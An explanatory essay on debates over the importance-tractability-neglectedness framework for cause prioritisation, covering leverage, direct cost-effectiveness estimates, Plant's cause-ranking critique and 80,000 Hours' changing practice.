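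### Leverage instead of neglectedness

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider the usual definitions perfectly sensible but find them most intuitive when returns are logarithmic. Under constant returns, tractability as formally defined rises in proportion to the work already done, which is odd for a measure of how easy a problem is to solve.

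They offer an alternative in which tractability is the average progress per unit of work over the whole course of solving the problem. They replace neglectedness with "leverage", which is progress per unit of work at the current margin divided by that average. In symbols, where W is the work done so far, X is progress, and W₀ and X₀ are the amounts that would count as a full solution,

dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × [(dX/dW) ÷ (X₀/W₀)].

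The first factor is tractability and the second is leverage. Under constant returns, leverage is always 1, because the next worker achieves as much as the average one. Leverage can be high even for a problem that already receives a lot of work. This version therefore extends to constant and increasing returns, according to the EA Forum page on the framework.

However, the user now has to estimate the total work needed for a full solution. Suppose the first $10 million has solved 10% of a problem and each doubling of total spending solves another 10%. Nine more doublings would finish it, at a total cost of $5.12 billion, and the next dollar would achieve about 74 times as much as the average dollar, so leverage is about 74. If the first $10 million had solved 40%, six doublings would be enough, the total would be $640 million, and leverage would be only about 9, even though the next dollar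 would solve the same share of the problem. Leverage avoids the odd behaviour of formal tractability, but it replaces a budget that people can often look up with a guess about the total cost of a full solution.

### Broad problems and specific actions

In March 2025, Trevor Levin wrote in *tlevin's Quick takes* that neglectedness is "just a heuristic for tractability". He argued that the formal version breaks one hard question into two hard ones, and that people should look at importance and at tractability at the current margin. He often heard people reject projects with "but that's not neglected" when nobody had examined them closely. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, for example, yet Open Philanthropy's programme in that field supported Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design. Michael Dickens replied that "scientific research" was too broad a category,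 and that he couldn't think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected.

David Moss suggested that the usefulness of a neglectedness score depends on what the donor is assessing. Someone who knows only that malaria is a big problem and that progress against it is easy still needs to ask whether other people are already supplying everything needed. But someone who asks whether providing more bednets would reduce malaria, given what others are providing, has already accounted for their contributions. Levin thought neglectedness might instead be more useful for assessing specific solutions than broad fields, because a large budget can make a broad field look worse than it is, whereas it matters a great deal whether someone has already tried a specific solution. Moss agreed that this matters but didn't regard it as an application of the neglectedness criterion.

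The strongest reply to Levin was that a grant's value depends on what would happen without it. Karthik Tadepalli gave the example of opinion polls on AI safety. If think tanks and funders were already planning to run them, another grant would achieve nothing, however important and tractable the work was. Benjamin Tereick made a similar point about research, where it helps to ask whether someone else will solve the problem anyway, and Levin conceded that this seemed "quite relevant". A donor assessing a specific grant therefore has to find out what others are funding. But once the estimate of the grant's effect accounts for other funders' plans, adding a neglectedness score would count the same information twice.

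## Whether direct cost-effectiveness estimates make the framework redundant

A donor who can estimate what a grant will achieve, allowing for other funders' plans, seems not to need the three factors. Halstead drew this conclusion in his 2019 post, but only for cases where a direct estimate is workable. Such an estimate takes fewer steps because the donor doesn't have to measure the whole problem or add up what everyone spends on it. It also avoids assuming diminishing returns, which is an advantage over versions of the framework like Halstead's but not over the formal version, which doesn't assume them either.

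Direct estimates can replace the framework most easily when donors compare health charities. Giving What We Can, which encourages effective giving, pointed out that Britain's National Health Service will pay up to about $25,000 for one more year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $7,500, which would buy a British patient less than four months of healthy life at the NHS's maximum price. A shortage of funding in poor countries helps explain the gap, but a donor can compare the two figures without measuring that shortage.

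### Economists and asteroids

Halstead also relied on direct estimates where the evidence was much thinner. One came from Lant Pritchett, a development economist who compared anti-poverty programmes with research and advocacy for economic growth. One of these programmes, Graduation, gives very poor households an asset such as livestock, along with training and support. Across five countries, it returned an average of $1.72 for every dollar spent.

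To estimate the return on growth research, Pritchett started with the cost of the whole economics profession. If the world has 40,000 economists and each costs $150,000 a year, the profession costs $6 billion a year, or $300 billion from 1960 to 2010. China's change of economic strategy in that period produced about $14 trillion of additional output. If five decades of economics raised the probability of that change by four percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, about 1.9 times the cost. Halstead thought economists had probably achieved much more than this, which would make research and advocacy for growth the better investment.

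The result depends heavily on the guessed probability. At 3.6 percentage points, the Graduation programme would do better. A commenter doubted that economists deserved any credit, since developing countries were already looking to the West for lessons. The figure of 1.9 is also an average over all the profession's work, whereas a donor would be funding additional economists. If the next dollar achieved half as much as the average one, the return would be only about 0.9 to 1. Pritchett's method avoids having to estimate how much good economic growth could do in total, which would raise awkward questions about how to value the distant future, but a donor still has to judge how returns change as a field grows.

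Halstead also used an estimate from Jason Matheny's work on reducing the risk of human extinction. As Halstead reports it, a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. That amounts to 8 billion lives, nearly all of them in future generations, since an asteroid is very unlikely to kill everyone alive today. Halstead could conclude that the system is more cost-effective than almost all global health programmes without knowing how much the world spends on preventing extinction.

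The estimate assumes that nobody else will build the system. If governments would otherwise build it ten years later, the donor has bought only ten years of protection. And $1 million buys a twenty-thousandth of the protection only if others pay for the rest. Plant made the general point that anyone estimating a solution's effect has to consider the resources going to the problem anyway. The donor needs to know whether anyone else will pay for an asteroid defence, but not how much the world spends on all extinction risks.

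### Ranking causes by their best solutions

Halstead treated ranking causes and evaluating interventions as separate tasks, and argued that the second could often replace the first. Plant argued in his thesis chapter that the two tasks are mostly the same.

In Plant's view, a donor can dismiss a whole cause only by knowing something about all its solutions. A single factor can be enough to rule a cause out. For example, opposition to gun control in the United States may be so strong that no campaign could succeed. Climate change may already have so many people working on it that one more would make almost no difference. Saving a rare species of beetle may do too little good.

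Ranking the remaining causes requires an estimate of how much of each problem extra resources would solve. Plant questioned whether this estimate could come from anything other than particular things people might do with the money. Since the donor wants to do the most good, the relevant options are the best ones anyone knows of. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" therefore means that the best solutions we know of for poverty do more good per dollar than those for climate change.

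Peter Singer, one of Plant's supervisors, asked whether people need to compare solutions before saying that poverty is a higher priority than opera houses. Plant replied that they don't need to study the solutions carefully, but they still rely on a view about the best ones. Nobody would rank opera houses above poverty just because some opera projects do more good than some badly run poverty programmes.

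Plant therefore proposed a three-step procedure:

1. Screen out problems that clearly have no cost-effective solution, using any one of the factors.
2. Estimate intuitively how cost-effective the best solutions to each remaining problem are, using all three factors together.
3. Calculate the cost-effectiveness of particular solutions explicitly.

The last two steps differ mainly in whether someone makes the estimate in their head or on paper. On this view, the framework is a rough way of making a direct estimate rather than an alternative to one.

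Plant's argument works well for problems with established programmes. 80,000 Hours now tells readers to judge solvability partly by identifying the best ways to help and asking how cost-effective they would be. The argument works less well for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Cotton-Barratt's estimate for nuclear fusion used a guess about the problem's total difficulty and didn't evaluate any particular reactor design.

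If a cause's rank depends on its best known solution, a cause will rank too low when people have overlooked a good one. Once they have dismissed the cause, they have little reason to look again. Plant (2019), in *Doing Good Badly?*, thought this might partly explain why effective altruists had overlooked mental health, which he argued could be an even more cost-effective way to improve lives than alleviating poverty. He concluded that the usual method was not "as illuminating a tool as we might have thought and hoped". His alternative, cause mapping, starts by listing the ways to make progress on a problem and the obstacles to each. For unhappiness, he considered six kinds of mechanism, from changing people's circumstances to changing their brain chemistry, and five kinds of obstacle, such as a lack of money or knowledge. Each combination suggests solutions that a quicker search might miss.

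A commenter on a forum summary of the thesis disagreed that only the best intervention in each cause matters, because a large donor may use up the best opportunity and need others, and some people will be better suited to the second-best option. The commenter also noted that re-examining dismissed causes takes time away from causes that nobody has examined. Plant was sceptical of any heuristic for judging an entire problem. The commenter answered that Plant had founded the Happier Lives Institute to improve human wellbeing in the near term before anyone had thoroughly compared the alternatives, so he too seemed to have relied on some heuristic. The commenter's position is easier to act on, since nobody can study every intervention before choosing a field, but it gives people a reason to treat their early rankings as provisional.

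### Choosing a different breakdown

*Should you still use the ITN framework?*, a 2022 forum post, recommends Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that break an unknown quantity into others that are easier to guess. The post acknowledges that multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness is one such calculation, but its author had almost never seen anyone finish it. Instead, people would describe a cause as, say, highly important and moderately neglected, which could make choosing between causes seem like a matter of taste. The post also criticizes an 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk for measuring tractability per unit of "effort" but neglectedness in dollars, a mismatch that anyone who tried to multiply the two would have noticed.

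The post uses violence against women to show how a different breakdown can help. An earlier article had argued at length that the problem was important, neglected and somewhat tractable. The 68,500 deaths a year it reported were about a tenth of those from malaria, so importance wasn't the strongest part of the case. But several studies had found programmes that saved a year of healthy life for about $100. Even if flaws in the studies meant the true cost was ten times higher, the programmes would be about as cost-effective as the author believed GiveWell's top charities were. A critic can then ask whether the studies are reliable and whether a tenfold discount is enough.

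One commenter thought the post's real message was that the three factors are only one way to make a Fermi estimate of impact. The author largely agreed, and said the criticism was of how people used the framework in practice.

### Why people keep the three factors

Direct estimates are hard to make for many problems. 80,000 Hours cites political advocacy, where circumstances constantly change, and original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Even when the data exist, comparing health with climate change requires an exchange rate between years of healthy life and tonnes of carbon dioxide.

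The commenter on Halstead's post who preferred to think about doublings suggested asking three questions about technical AI safety: how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it a doubling of money or researchers would solve, and how much people already spend on it. The commenter thought it was easier to spot an implausible answer to one of these than an implausible overall estimate, but acknowledged that the effect of a doubling was still the hardest part to judge.

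A commenter on *Should you still use the ITN framework?* argued that keeping the factors separate also makes a judgement more robust. In a single calculation, changing one guessed probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million can turn a "fantastic deal" into a "garbage deal". Considering several criteria separately can stop any one from dominating. The commenter drew on Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking, which follows a chain of assumptions to one answer, and cluster thinking, which weighs several perspectives and limits the influence of each.

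The post's author asked how the commenter would compare a cause that scores 10 for importance and 1 on each of the other two criteria with a cause that scores 1 for importance and 2 on each of the others. Multiplying the scores gives 10 and 4, which favours the first cause even though it scores lower on two of the three criteria. The donor has to combine the scores somehow, and multiplying them makes the result just as sensitive to a tenfold error as any other calculation. Limiting the influence of each criterion reduces that sensitivity, but it can also hide a real tenfold advantage. The commenter accepted that this approach would work equally well with different criteria.

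The factors are more clearly useful for screening. The 2022 post accepts them for one-minute judgements and for new causes where nobody has an intervention in mind, though for new causes it would use only importance and neglectedness. Screening is safer when the gap between causes is large. If Kwa is right that tractability varies by only two or three powers of ten among serious candidates, higher tractability is unlikely to make up for a cause being 10,000 times worse on importance divided by resources. It could easily make up for a cause being 50 times worse, and a donor who drops such a cause without looking for solutions risks the mistake that worried Plant.

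Halstead conceded much of this. He thought the framework could save time when people had little idea what more money would achieve, and that it settled cases where one problem was clearly better on all three factors. He objected to relying on it for difficult, high-stakes decisions, such as choosing between global poverty and climate change, which could redirect tens of millions of dollars. He thought that choice required detailed work on questions such as whether health or economic growth does more for poor people, and whether charities can speed up energy innovation. Learning more about such questions brings a donor closer to a direct estimate.

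### What the scores imply

Anyone who fills in all three factors of the formal version has made a cost-effectiveness estimate, whether or not they state it. 80,000 Hours publishes a table that converts total scores into the effect of one extra worker. An older version of its rankings gave risks from AI a total of 27 and health in poor countries 21. Two points represent a factor of ten, so readers can work out where these totals fall among the published conversions.

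| Total score | Healthy years saved per year by one extra worker | Equivalent reduction in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 27 (risks from AI) | about 316,000 | about 0.0003% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 0.00001% |
| 21 (health in poor countries) | about 316 | about 0.0000003% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0000001% |

Taken literally, 80,000 Hours' older scores meant that an extra worker would do 1,000 times as much good on AI risk as on health in poor countries. Readers could add up to four points for personal fit, which raised global health to 25 for someone exceptionally suited to it. That was still below the score for AI risk without any points for fit, so the same person should have chosen AI risk even if they were a bad fit for it. Yet 80,000 Hours warns that people who find a field totally demotivating will have almost no impact there.

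A direct estimate can test such scores where data exist. At the rubric's implied $100,000 per worker, a score of 21 means about $316 per healthy year. The table treats a life as 50 healthy years, so this is about $16,000 per life, roughly twice the $7,500 that Giving What We Can quoted for the Against Malaria Foundation. That is close for such coarse scores, but the match may be partly luck. The neglectedness score that St Jules questioned understated spending on health in poor countries about thirtyfold. If that score went into the total of 21, correcting it would lower the total by about three points and raise the implied cost to nearly $500,000 per life. The gap between that figure and $7,500 would mean either that the tractability score was too low or that the best charities are far more effective than the field as a whole. A donor who follows Plant would use the estimate for the best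 charities.

80,000 Hours doesn't take its scores literally either. It calls the converted figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores for comparisons. By some of the scores, one problem was 10,000 times more pressing than another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the differences are that large. An extreme score may reflect an unnoticed mistake, and work on a seemingly minor problem may prove useful in unexpected ways. For these reasons, it also uses other evidence in its overall assessments.

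### Current practice

80,000 Hours has since dropped the scores from its list of problems. Arden, its website director, explained on the EA Forum that the calculations weren't driving the organisation's views and gave a misleading sense of precision. Arden started from the previous list and decided the new rankings after surveying staff and outside advisers. Arden added that the framework still "substantially drives our views".

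80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes the new ranking as a best current guess. 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research and other work that helps people tackle problems in general, partly because such work was hard to rank against the problems themselves. It says it is "pretty sure" the order of its current list is wrong in at least some ways.

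80,000 Hours' career guide still uses both kinds of estimate. The guide's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* suggests that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more effective than work on global health. AI risk receives about 1% as many resources, so logarithmic returns would give this figure if the two problems were equally large and tractable. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is larger but less tractable, and keeps 100 as an attempt to balance these considerations.

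The guide then makes a direct estimate. If 10,000 people could together reduce the risk by 1%, that would be worth at least 80 million lives, or 8,000 lives per person. This is perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career, and the guide describes it as a low estimate. But the direct estimate still depends on a judgement about tractability, because the 1% is offered only as a plausible guess. Only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so estimating what 10,000 could achieve is much like estimating the effect of doubling the workforce several times.

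Plant's argument implies that researchers should compare specific interventions across causes, but very few do. In 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that ten effective altruism organisations spent about 89% of their prioritisation staff time comparing interventions within a single cause, 9% comparing causes and 2% comparing interventions from different causes. It thought the movement might be badly misallocating this effort. Comparing causes can draw attention to whole fields that people would otherwise miss, but it can also lead people to dismiss a field that contains excellent interventions. Comparing interventions across causes avoids that problem but requires difficult assumptions about how to measure very different benefits on one scale.

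The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which accounted for about four fifths of the time spent comparing causes, closed in July 2025. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on the transition to advanced AI, and it no longer actively investigates unrelated problems.
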